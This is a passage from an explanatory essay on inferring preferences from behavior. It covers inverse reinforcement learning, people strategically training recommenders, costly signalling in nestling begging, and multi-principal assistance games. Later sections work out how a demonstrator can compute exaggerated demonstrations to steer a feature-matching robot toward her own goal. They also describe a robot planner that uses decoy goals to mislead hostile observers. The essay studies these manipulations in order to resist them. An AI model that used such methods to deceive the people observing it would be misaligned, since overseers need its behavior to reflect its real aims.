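# How observed agents manipulate inferences about their preferences, and how observers can resist

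## Reading preferences from behavior, and why an observed agent might mislead

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists have estimated preferences from choices since the 1970s. In machine learning, the same task is called inverse reinforcement learning, which means computing a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would explain the observed behavior. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they independently arrived at similar mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

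Inferring preferences from behavior involves an observed agent, meaning the person, animal or program whose behavior serves as evidence, and an observer, who infers preferences from that behavior and then acts on the inference. Some observers, such as parents and well-designed household robots, are helpers, meaning that their own goals include the welfare of those they observe. Once an observed agent knows that a helper is watching, it can use its behavior both to get things done now and to influence what the helper does later. The best behavior for one purpose may be poor for the other.

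### From choices to utilities

Most methods start from a model of how preferences produce choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one such model covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. An agent with utility function *u*, facing a set of options *C*, picks option *c* with probability

$$P(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta u(c')}}$$

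The number β measures how reliably the agent picks what it prefers. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. The observer runs the model backward with Bayes' rule:

$$P(u \mid c) \propto P(c \mid u)\,P(u)$$

Here *P(u)* is the probability the observer assigned to each utility function *u* before seeing the choice. Seeing the choice raises the probability of the utility functions that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

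The method cannot reliably show which of two people has stronger preferences, because choices depend on utility only through its product with β, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Someone with mild preferences who chooses consistently can behave exactly like someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically. Researchers usually avoid this problem by fixing β in advance. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. But an observer who assumes the same β for everyone will mistake more consistent choices for stronger preferences.

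The standard methods also assume that the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching. An observer who assumes this is called a naive observer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that classic inverse reinforcement learning is guaranteed to be the right response only if the person acts optimally "in isolation as if no robot exists". *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) finds the same assumption throughout the online economy, where platforms treat a skipped video as evidence about the viewer and the video, but never about the algorithm that served it.

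A naive observer can infer the wrong preferences even when no one is trying to fool it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign. The campaign changed users' behavior, the recommendation algorithm learned from the changed behavior, and the effect on engagement outlasted the campaign.

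### A helper with two people to serve

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot helper's goal should be its owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should not start wanting coffee itself. They study the case of one person and mention a group with competing aims as an extension. For a group, the usual objective is social welfare, here the sum of everyone's utility, so the helper picks the action with the highest sum of inferred utilities.

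Take a helper that can do one of two tasks each day for two people, A and B.

| | Task x | Task y |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 6 | 5 |
| Worth to B | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 9 |
| Sum if A seems to value x at 9 | 11 | 9 |

The helper should do y. If A can make it believe that x is worth 9 to her, it will do x.

The formula shows how she might do that. Suppose the helper is sure of every number except A's value for x, which it puts at 6 with probability 95 percent and at 9 with probability 5 percent. Its estimate is 6.15, so it does y. A then twice gives up something the helper knows is worth 8 to her in order to do x herself. With β = 1, a person who values x at 6 would make that choice 12 percent of the time, and a person who values it at 9 would make it 73 percent of the time. Two such choices multiply the odds on 9 by about 38. This raises the helper's probability for 9 to 66 percent and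 its estimate of A's value for x to about 8. The sum for x is now about 10, so the helper switches to x.

A lost 2 with each of her two sacrifices, or 4 in total. In return she gets x instead of y, which gains her 1 a day, while B loses 2 a day. She comes out ahead only if the help lasts more than four days. After ten days, A is 6 better off and B is 20 worse off.

In general, let *d* be the helper's decision when A behaves honestly, *d′* its decision after she has faked, *T* the number of times it acts on the decision, and *k* the cost of faking, meaning what she loses by behaving against her true preferences. Manipulation pays when

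$$T\,[u_A(d') - u_A(d)] > k$$

This condition doesn't include B's loss, so if A cares only about herself, she will do him any amount of harm for a small gain. It also implies that faking is worthless unless it changes a decision. Raising the helper's estimate from 6.15 to 6.9 gains A nothing, and raising it from 8 to 12 gains her nothing further. When *k* is close to zero, as with a click on a "like" button, nearly any gain is enough to make faking worthwhile.

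How much A must sacrifice to mislead the helper depends on how much the helper trusts what it sees. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) contains a proof that when a person makes one choice against her true preference, the likelihood of that preference falls exponentially in the β the observer assumes. The paper is about people who choose badly, but the same arithmetic applies to people who choose in order to mislead. If the helper assumes β = 3, a single sacrifice of 2 is enough to change its mind. If it assumes β = 0.3, A needs five such sacrifices, totaling 10. The paper's advice to lean toward a low β when people choose unreliably therefore also gives some protection against A, but it makes the helper learn more slowly from honest people.

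A helper could avoid inferring tastes. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, note that programs with prosocial objectives usually get direct access to one another's rewards, which nobody has outside a simulation. Each of their agents instead learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to the others. In two of their three test games, the best such agents matched agents that had the true rewards. This kind of helper values x for A at whatever x would be worth to itself, so its estimate would not rise in response to A's sacrifices or to those of an honest person with unusual tastes.

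Economists call a procedure strategyproof when no participant can ever gain by misrepresenting its preferences. A helper that maximizes the sum of inferred utilities is not strategyproof, since A gained by misrepresenting hers. A helper that let A choose the task on odd days and B on even days would be strategyproof. She would choose x, he would choose y, and neither could do better by pretending. But this helper doesn't account for how strongly each of them prefers a task. Welfare averages 8.5 a day, compared with 9 for the original helper when A is honest and 8 when she misleads it. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard also shows that strategyproof procedures are scarce. Cen and colleagues propose a related standard for platforms. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to adapt their behavior to it and guarantees them some minimum payoff. Alternatively,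 an observer could keep inferring preferences but model A as someone who may be misrepresenting hers.

### What counts as manipulation

An agent manipulates an observer when it chooses its behavior to give the observer a false belief about the agent's preferences, for its own gain. The choice need not be conscious. The behavior can come from deliberation, training or natural selection, as long as it occurs because of its effect on the observer.

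It comes in several forms. In feigned need, an agent acts as if it values help more than it does. For example, a boy who can do fractions stares at the page until his father does them for him. In exaggeration, an agent acts as if a real preference were stronger than it is, as A did. A housemate who finds the living room slightly cool may watch television in a coat and scarf until somebody turns up the heating. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) describes an online version, in which a user likes, comments on and watches a niche kind of content more often than she wants to in the moment so that the platform will keep supplying it. In false priority, an agent acts as if it values something it does not, in order to trade it away or to hide what it does value. For example, when two sisters divide their late mother's furniture, the one who wants the piano argues for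 an hour about the dining table, then gives it up in exchange for the piano.

Honest people also put on behavior for an observer's benefit. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people showing it to a learner. Their model of a teacher inverts the formula a second time. Where a person doing a task picks a course of action *j* because it serves her utility *u*, a teacher picks it because it would lead a naive observer to infer *u*:

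$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid u) \propto P(u \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most informative option. In one experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of colored tiles, some safe and some penalized. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered over the safe colors and doubled back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for the doing group. These detours made the routes less efficient but gave better evidence of the rewards. Even a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not model the demonstrator as a teacher, recovered the true rewards better from the showing group.

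The same mathematics can also be used to deceive. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for robot paths that friendly observers can read and hostile ones cannot. For friendly observers, the planner favors paths that make the true goal probable early on. For hostile ones, one of its strategies puts a decoy goal into the same expression, so the robot heads for the decoy before curving away to its real goal. Odd or wasteful behavior can therefore be either teaching or manipulation, depending on whether the observer's belief ends up closer to the truth.

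Allowing for the possibility that an agent is teaching carries its own risk. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that does not know whether a person is teaching or just acting. They prove that reading the behavior literally is safer if the robot may be wrong about which. This supports the naive observer, but the proof covers games in which the person and robot have the same payoff. A and B want different tasks, so at least one of them does not share the helper's goal.

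An agent's errors can also mislead an observer, even when the agent doesn't intend to. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. The standard model would conclude that he values smoking. They built a model that allows for temptation and mistaken beliefs, and applied it to someone who ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, because the route taken suggested that they had planned to eat there but gave in to temptation near the donut store. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred the donut store.

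If A's preferences really change, her new behavior reflects them accurately. If she does x so often that it comes to be worth 9 to her, the helper is right to switch. A practical check is to ask whether the behavior would continue if the observer left. The smoker would go on smoking, and A would go on choosing x if her tastes had changed but stop if she had been faking. A teacher would also stop, so this check cannot replace asking whether the belief was true.

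### Listeners who train their recommender

The definition is harder to apply to a listener who plays songs he does not enjoy only so that a music service will recommend songs he does. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behavior in this way. They recruited 750 participants and analyzed data from 657, after excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme scores. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random whatever the listener did, so the groups of participants differed only in what the researchers had told them.

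The researchers told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no such information.

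Listeners who thought that likes counted used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time counted. Promising listeners personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 quick skips and 6.9 clicks on the player's other controls, and shortened the time they spent on each song.

Part of the first result could be compliance, since people who are told about likes may click "like" to oblige. Compliance explains the effect of promising recommendations less well, because the promise mentioned no button. If people were steering the algorithm, those with recommendations at stake should have responded more strongly to being told what it tracked, but they did not. The researchers suggest that listeners already believed likes were the most effective signal and used them more regardless of what they had just been told.

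In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described deliberately influencing the services they use at home. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

The experiment shows that people behave differently when they expect an algorithm to learn from them. It cannot show that they deceived it, because the researchers had no independent measure of what anyone liked, and the extra likes may have been honest. The survey comments are more informative. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but loved the band and punk music in general, so he gave the song a thumbs-up to hear more of the kind. This misinforms the service about one song but gives it better information about his taste. He is teaching the service, because it will mostly use the information about his taste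 to choose his next songs. Another participant withholds likes from songs he enjoys when he likes only one type of song by the artist. He is also teaching the algorithm, by correcting for an inference he expects it to get wrong. A third participant is manipulating YouTube, even if the only party she misleads is a company. She clicks "like" on videos she dislikes and "dislike" on videos she likes, and leaves the room with them playing, so that YouTube cannot work out her preferences.

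The verdict on the punk fan changes if his clicks affect other people's recommendations. Many services predict one user's tastes from those of similar users, so his thumbs-up may lead the service to recommend a song to strangers who will not like it. Of the 100 users whom Fedorova and colleagues surveyed, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect what others saw. Readers who boost neglected authors they would not otherwise read create a false belief about their own tastes, but the definition excludes them because they do it for someone else's sake. In the researchers' model, such a campaign can raise the welfare of users as a whole.

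In their theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues find that steering can also raise a platform's payoff if the algorithm stays fixed and the platform's interests are close enough to the user's. But when the platform changes its algorithm, behavior adapted to the old one is a poor guide to behavior under the new one. Likes may go up after an update because listeners enjoy the new songs more, or because they enjoy them less and are working harder to get different ones.

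## Chicks that beg and parents that feed them

When a parent bird lands at its nest, the chicks gape, stretch and call, and the parent uses this display to decide which to feed. The parent has a reason to help, since it passes on its genes through chicks that survive. But food given to one chick cannot feed another or keep the parent fit for a later brood, so a parent usually wants to give each chick less than the chick wants. A nearly full chick could gain by begging as if it were starving.

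In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that when two animals' interests conflict, a signal between them is reliable only if it handicaps the sender. He was trying to explain the elaborate ornaments of male animals. The principle applies less obviously to parents and chicks, because their interests partly coincide.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith, a biologist known for applying game theory to evolution, extended Zahavi's idea to relatives in 1991. He named his game after Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century statesman who, while wounded at the battle of Zutphen, reportedly gave his water to another soldier, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine."

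In the game, a donor holds one item that will save whoever consumes it. A recipient is either needy or healthy, and only the recipient knows which. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, write the chances of survival like this:

| | Donor keeps the item | Donor gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 − *d* |
| Needy recipient | 1 − *a* | 1 |
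| Healthy recipient | 1 − *b* | 1 |

The recipient can beg, which lowers its survival by *c* whether or not it gets the item. Each player tries to maximize its own survival plus *k* times the other's, a sum biologists call inclusive fitness. In this game *k* is relatedness, not the cost of faking, and it equals 0.5 for a parent and its chick.

A healthy recipient that begs successfully gains *b*, pays *c*, and loses a further *kd* because its relative is worse off. Faking therefore pays whenever *b* is greater than *c* + *kd*. By the same reasoning, a needy recipient should beg only if *a* is greater than *c* + *kd*. Needy recipients beg and healthy ones stay silent when

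$$a \ge c + kd \ge b$$

The donor also has to want to respond. Giving costs it *d* and brings it *k* times whatever the recipient gains, so it will feed the needy and refuse the healthy when

$$a \ge \frac{d}{k} \ge b$$

With *k* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, the donor loses 0.2 by giving and gains 0.4 if the recipient is needy, but only 0.15 if the recipient is healthy. The donor would therefore like to feed only the needy. But a healthy recipient gains 0.3 from the item and loses only 0.1 through the donor's loss, so it will feign need whenever begging reduces its payoff by less than 0.2.

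Begging can also fail because it reduces the recipient's survival too much. In Maynard Smith's original payoffs, restated in *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), begging multiplies the recipient's survival by 1 − *c* instead of subtracting *c* from it. Feeding a needy recipient that has begged therefore benefits the donor by only 0.4(1 − *c*), rather than 0.4. Once *c* is above 0.5, this benefit is less than the 0.2 the donor gives up, so the donor stops responding even though the begging is sincere. With these numbers, honest begging is stable only if *c* is between 0.2 and 0.5. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's simpler version, the donor's response does not depend on *c*, and the upper limit is 0.7, above which needy recipients stop begging.

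Begging can also be honest when it does the beggar no harm. If the item were worth less than 0.1 to a healthy recipient, the harm to its relative would outweigh the gain, so the recipient would have no reason to fake need. Maynard Smith later recalled that he had not thought of this until he built the model.

### When honesty costs more than it is worth

Suppose that half of all recipients are needy and that begging lowers a recipient's chance of survival by 0.2, the smallest reduction that keeps healthy recipients from begging. A needy recipient begs and gets the item, and each player survives with probability 0.8. The donor's inclusive fitness is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. When the recipient is healthy, the donor keeps the item and its inclusive fitness is 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35. The donor's average inclusive fitness is therefore 1.275. The table compares this with the average for a donor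 that always gives, or never gives, to a recipient that never begs.

| | Donor's inclusive fitness | Recipient's inclusive fitness | Sum of the two survival chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest begging | 1.275 | 1.2 | 1.65 |
| Always give | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Never give | 1.225 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

Both sides would do better if the donor gave the item away without requiring a signal. Bergstrom and Lachmann raised this objection to costly signaling among relatives, because a system of honest signals can be stable and still leave everyone worse off than no signals would.

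This is because the loss from begging has little to do with the value of the information it provides. When the donor learns that a recipient is healthy, it saves 0.2 but loses 0.15 through its relative, for a net gain of 0.05. Recipients are healthy half the time, so the gain averages 0.025. Needy recipients each lose 0.2 to provide this information, and the donor's share of that loss averages 0.05, twice the value of the information.

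The cost needed to keep begging honest depends on how tempted a healthy recipient is to beg, not on how many healthy recipients there are. As the needy become more common, more recipients bear that cost, and there are fewer healthy ones to screen out. In this example, both sides do better with always giving than with honest begging once more than a third of recipients are needy. Below a third, the donor does better with honest begging. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out a disturbing consequence: one very rare type of recipient, if tempted enough to lie, can force all the common types to bear a high cost to be believed.

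Relatives can get stuck in the worse arrangement because neither side gains by changing alone. Where donors feed only beggars, a needy recipient that stays silent looks healthy and gets no food. A donor that starts feeding silent recipients while the needy ones still beg wastes food on healthy ones.

Always giving is stable only if the donor's loss is smaller than *k* times the average recipient's gain, which here means smaller than 0.275. When the loss is larger, the alternative to honest begging is that nobody gets anything, so recipients prefer costly begging, although the donor may not. The problem with costly begging also arises in a version by the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen, where both players' need can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that both sides in this version do worse with costly begging whenever their relatedness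 is below about 0.82, as it is for every ordinary parent and chick.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested which arrangement learners reach on their own. They had pairs of reinforcement learning programs play the game for 500 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times. When relatedness was 0.8 and the donor lost only 0.1 by giving, the donor learned to give every time in 94.6 percent of runs. The recipient's most common strategy, learned in 46.1 percent of runs, was never to signal. This supports Bergstrom and Lachmann less than it appears to, because the recipient's need stayed the same throughout each run. The donor could therefore learn from its own payoffs whether giving was worthwhile, and a signal would have given it no further information.

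### Begging as a price for food

Real parents divide food among chicks with many degrees of hunger. The biologist Charles Godfray modeled this in 1991, and his became the most influential account of begging. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, give his equations. A chick that gets an amount of food *z* has fitness

$$U(1-e^{-qz})$$

where *q* is its condition. A chick with a low *q* needs more food to do equally well. The parent keeps the rest of its total *Z*, which is worth *G*(*Z* − *z*) to its future offspring. Godfray set *U* = 1 and *G* = 0.08. The parent and the chick each count the other side's fitness at half its value.

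The parent should keep feeding the chick until one more unit of food would add only 0.16 to the chick's fitness, since half of that equals the 0.08 the parent gives up. The chick gives the parent's 0.08 loss half weight, so it wants to keep eating until another unit would add only 0.04. For a chick with *q* = 1, the parent's ideal amount is 1.83 and the chick's is 3.22. For a better-off chick with *q* = 3, the amounts are 0.98 and 1.44.

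Begging can settle this conflict by discouraging the chick from asking for more than the parent would choose to give. Suppose the chick loses 0.12 in fitness by begging for each additional unit of food. It already loses 0.04 per unit through its future siblings, so its total loss is 0.16 per unit, and it will ask for exactly what the parent would have chosen. The *q* = 1 chick begs for 0.86 units more than the *q* = 3 chick. It loses 0.10 through the extra begging and 0.03 through its siblings, but the extra food raises its own fitness by 0.22. If the *q* = 3 chick begged as much, it would lose the same amounts and gain only 0.05.

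In Godfray's model, begging harms well-fed and hungry chicks equally, but chicks still beg honestly because a hungry chick gains more from being fed. Számadó and colleagues object that there is little evidence that the harm is equal. They prove that if it can vary with the chick's condition, there are infinitely many ways it could vary that would keep chicks honest. In some of them, begging at the honest level does no harm or even benefits the chick, but begging more than its hunger warrants must still be harmful. Measuring how much energy a hungry chick spends on honest begging therefore doesn't show what would happen to a chick that exaggerated.

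### Cheap begging that parents half believe

Parents may be able to learn something from begging even if it does the chick little harm. *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) showed that signals in the Sidney game can be honest without harming the sender, and that everyone does better with these signals than with ones that do harm. But the harmless signals are vague. Chicks with a range of needs all give the same call, and the parent treats each as an average member of the group. A chick just outside the group can't exaggerate slightly, because it would have to claim the average need of much hungrier chicks, and might take food that its relatives need more.

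Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger studied a different possibility, called a hybrid equilibrium, in which some chicks lie and parents believe some of the begging. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) show that it exists when begging does too little harm to healthy chicks to keep them honest, and a parent that knows nothing about a chick would prefer to keep the food.

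Suppose the earlier numbers still hold, except that only one chick in ten is needy and a chick loses 0.1 by begging, half of what full honesty requires. If parents fed every beggar, all the healthy chicks would beg. Parents would then do better to feed nobody, and begging would be wasted effort. At equilibrium, every needy chick begs and so do 44 percent of the healthy ones, so one beggar in five is needy. Feeding a beggar is then worth 0.2 to a parent on average, the same amount the parent loses by feeding it. Parents feed half of the beggars, so a healthy chick can expect to gain 0.1 in food from begging, which equals what it loses by begging.

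This is a form of discounting, since parents respond to begging less often than they would if they trusted it. Food still goes more often to chicks that need it, with half of the needy ones getting fed compared with 22 percent of the healthy ones. But the parents are worse off than if no chick begged and no parent gave, with an inclusive fitness of 1.30 instead of 1.325. It would be 1.335 if begging cost 0.2 and were fully honest. The chicks average 1.175, compared with 1.15 if nobody begged and 1.2 under full honesty.

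Evolution may nevertheless favor partly honest begging. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which chicks could use either a signal that reduced their fitness enough to ensure full honesty or one that reduced it less. They started each version from many random mixtures of strategies and simulated 50,000 generations. In the vast majority of versions, populations were more likely to end up with partly honest begging than with fully honest begging. The exception was begging that had almost no effect on fitness, which rarely led to useful communication. The simulations left out mutation and chance, and compared fully honest begging with only one of the alternatives.

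*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests reached a similar outcome, developing partly informative signals. Nobody had yet identified a hybrid equilibrium in nature when Kane and Zollman wrote. One would be hard to spot, because a nest where some chicks lie and some parents ignore them looks much like a nest where everyone is honest and the measurements are noisy.

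### What chicks pay for begging

There is fairly good evidence that begging tracks hunger. Számadó and colleagues summarize the field as finding that needier offspring generally beg more intensely. It is less certain that parents infer hunger from begging. Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002), in *Begging for control*, argue that the same evidence fits models in which the chicks control who eats. If hungry chicks push harder for a place at the front and the parent fills the nearest mouth, begging determines who gets the food even if the parent infers nothing about hunger.

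How much begging burdens chicks is the most disputed part of the subject. Early studies measured how much oxygen begging chicks used and found that they spent little energy. Later researchers made some chicks beg longer than others and compared their growth. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012) collected the results in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*. Extra begging slowed growth by 0.81 to 0.98 standard deviations in canaries, magpies and southern shrikes, a large effect. In house sparrows, ring doves and tree swallows, the difference was at most 0.19. These results are more evenly split than the popular summary, which Scientific American gives in an article quoting Zollman, that begging is only a small burden in most bird species.

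Extra begging might still benefit a chick if it brought enough extra food, and Moreno-Rueda and Redondo also tested this possibility. They hand-fed 24 southern shrike chicks, three from each of eight nests, every hour for a day. One chick from each nest got its food as soon as it gaped. The second had to beg for about half a minute each time to get a similar ration. The third begged for just as long but received roughly a quarter more food. The researchers also injected a harmless protein into each chick's wing and measured the swelling a day later to gauge its immune response.

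| | Quick feeding | Long begging | Long begging, extra food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begging per hour (seconds) | 2 | 30 | 28 |
| Weight gained (grams) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Swelling (millimeters) | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The chicks with extra food grew faster than the others, but their immune response was about a third weaker than that of the chicks that hardly begged. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo concluded that exaggerated begging harms chicks more than it helps them. But wild shrike chicks beg for about 100 seconds an hour, so even the long-begging chicks begged much less than normal. The experiment compared modest begging with almost none, while the theory requires a penalty for begging beyond the honest level. The amount of extra food was also arbitrary, because nobody knows how much more a wild parent would bring to a chick that exaggerated.

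Redondo later helped run a stricter test, which contradicted the earlier result. In *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025) point out that in earlier experiments the researchers also handled and stimulated the chicks that begged longer more than the others. Stress can weaken the immune system, so the stimulation could have produced the apparent cost of begging. They took 58 spotless starling chicks, two from each of 29 nests, and carried each pair to every feeding together so that both heard the same recorded parental calls. One chick was fed at once and the other had to keep begging. Over two days, with 12 feedings a day, the chicks that had to wait begged much longer for the same amount of food. The researchers found no significant effect on any of 14 measures of health, including growth, immune function and oxidative stress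 (damage by reactive molecules produced as the body uses energy).

This is the strongest single experiment on the question because it had better controls, but it lasted two days. Chicks beg for as long as they are in the nest, so small costs could still build up over weeks. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* (2014) reports that chicks made to beg more used more energy over the whole experiment, although the difference was not significant in any single session. *Oxidative Stress Mediates Physiological Costs of Begging in Magpie (Pica pica) Nestlings* (2012) reports that magpie chicks that begged longer gained less weight and had weaker immune responses.

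A small begging cost might be enough to keep chicks honest. In the Sidney game, the cost needed to keep a healthy chick honest is *b* − *kd*, the food's value to that chick minus what it loses through its relatives. If another mouthful would raise a nearly full chick's survival by 0.12 but lose it 0.10 through its relatives, a begging cost of 0.02 would deter it. An experiment on a few dozen chicks is unlikely to detect a difference in survival that small. The low costs in the starling study are therefore evidence that begging is not a serious handicap, but they do not show that chicks could exaggerate at no cost.

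Predation is a less promising explanation for honest begging, even if loud begging attracts predators. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo note that a predator that finds a nest usually kills every chick in it, so a chick that begs honestly suffers as much as one that exaggerates.

### Begging to another species' parents

Cuckoos and cowbirds are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. A parasitic chick is unrelated to its hosts, so its *k* is zero, but the host responds to it as it would to its own young. In the worked example, a healthy host chick stops faking when it loses more than 0.2 from begging itself, because it also loses 0.1 through its parent. A healthy parasite doesn't lose that 0.1, so it fakes until the loss from begging reaches 0.3. If that loss were 0.25, only the parasite would fake.

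The theory therefore predicts that parasites will beg harder than equally hungry host chicks. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) compared the chicks of two cowbird species with those of their hosts and found that this is not always so. Brown-headed cowbird chicks did not beg significantly more intensely than yellow warbler chicks in any experimental treatment. Chicks of both cowbird species also adjusted their begging to their short-term need, even though they are unrelated to their hosts and so kinship gives them no reason to hold back.

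Intense begging by the parasites was as effective as begging by host chicks at getting the adults to bring food, but it did not always get the parasite fed. Shiny cowbird chicks in thrush nests were less successful at getting food from the adults. Lichtenstein and Dearborn suggest that differences in relative size, experience and the local risk of predation may explain why the two cowbird species behaved and fared differently.

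## Demonstrators who exaggerate to a robot that serves several people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied assistance games, in which a robot tries to serve one person without knowing at first what she wants. The two share a goal, so she gains nothing by misleading the robot. When several people with different aims share the robot, any of them may have a reason to mislead it, as A did.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) introduced this version of the game. A principal is someone on whose behalf another acts. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (December 2020) reworked the analysis in a paper with the same main title. In the version that both papers analyze most closely, each person first does some work herself while the robot watches. The robot then infers what everyone wants and acts to maximize the sum of their rewards. Everyone knows in advance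 that it will do this.

### Steering an average

The robot could estimate each person's reward separately and add up the estimates. In their experiments, Fickinger and colleagues used a simpler method that pools all the demonstrations and fits a single reward function to them. It describes each trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, by a list of features φ(τ), such as the number of steps spent on each kind of ground. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, ω·φ(τ), and that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The log-likelihood of *N* demonstrations is then

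$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega \cdot \phi(\tau_i) - N \log Z(\omega)$$

where *Z*(ω) adds up the exponentials for all possible trajectories. The likelihood is highest where the derivative with respect to ω is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[\phi(\tau)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i)$$

The method picks the reward function under which expected behavior has the same features as the average demonstration. Researchers call this feature matching.

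Anyone who knows the method can work backward from it. If φ\* stands for the features that person *i* would like the robot's behavior to have, the average will equal φ\* when she demonstrates

$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j)$$

This is *N* times her own ideal minus the sum of the others' contributions. Often no possible trajectory has exactly these features, so she chooses the one whose features have the smallest squared distance from them.

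Suppose Ana and Ben each have a vegetable plot and share a third. They water their own plots by hand while a robot watches, and the robot then gives the shared plot the average of the two amounts. Ana thinks 2 liters a day is right, and Ben thinks 6. If both are honest, the robot pours 4 liters. If Ben instead pours 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 liters on his own plot, the robot pours 6, the amount he wants. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal amount, Ben's loss on the shared plot falls from 4 to 0 while Ana's rises from 4 to 16, so their combined loss doubles from 8 to 16.

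Ana can retaliate. Her formula gives 2 × 2 − 10 = −6 liters, so the best she can do is pour nothing. If nobody can pour more than 10 liters, Ana ends up pouring 0 and Ben 10, and the robot pours 5. The result favors Ben because he has more room to exaggerate, since his ideal is 4 liters below the maximum and hers is only 2 above the minimum.

With squared losses, Ben's best amount depends only on how much he expects Ana to pour on average, as long as he has room to pour the amount the formula gives. Uncertainty about what she will pour makes his result less predictable, but it doesn't make him more honest.

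Fickinger and colleagues' program can plan an exaggerated demonstration efficiently, although voting theorists have sometimes hoped that manipulation would be too hard to compute in practice. If a robot's world allows four moves at each of 40 steps, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of moves. Instead of comparing them one by one, the program chooses how often the demonstrator should be in each place at each time so as to minimize the squared distance from the target features. Linear constraints keep these frequencies consistent with movements she could actually make. Computers can solve problems of this form in polynomial time, and in a small test world the program found its answer very quickly.

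### When lying paid in a simulated grid

The test world in the July paper was a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 steps per trajectory. One simulated person, the strategist, put weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the features. The program searched for her best demonstration, counting both the reward she earned while demonstrating and the effect on the robot. It ran this search with each of two partners, both of whom demonstrated honestly.

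The strategist did best by being honest when her partner cared only about the first feature, but a dishonest trajectory served her better when the partner cared only about the third, which was worth nothing to her. This is probably because the first partner wanted something she valued almost as much as her own favorite, so the average was already close to her ideal. Two partners are too few to show how much the strategist and her partner must disagree before lying helps her. The program also finds only an approximate best response, and both people were simulated.

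In December, Fickinger and colleagues varied how much the strategist cared about her own demonstration. They wrote her goal as

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}[R_i(\tau_R)]$$

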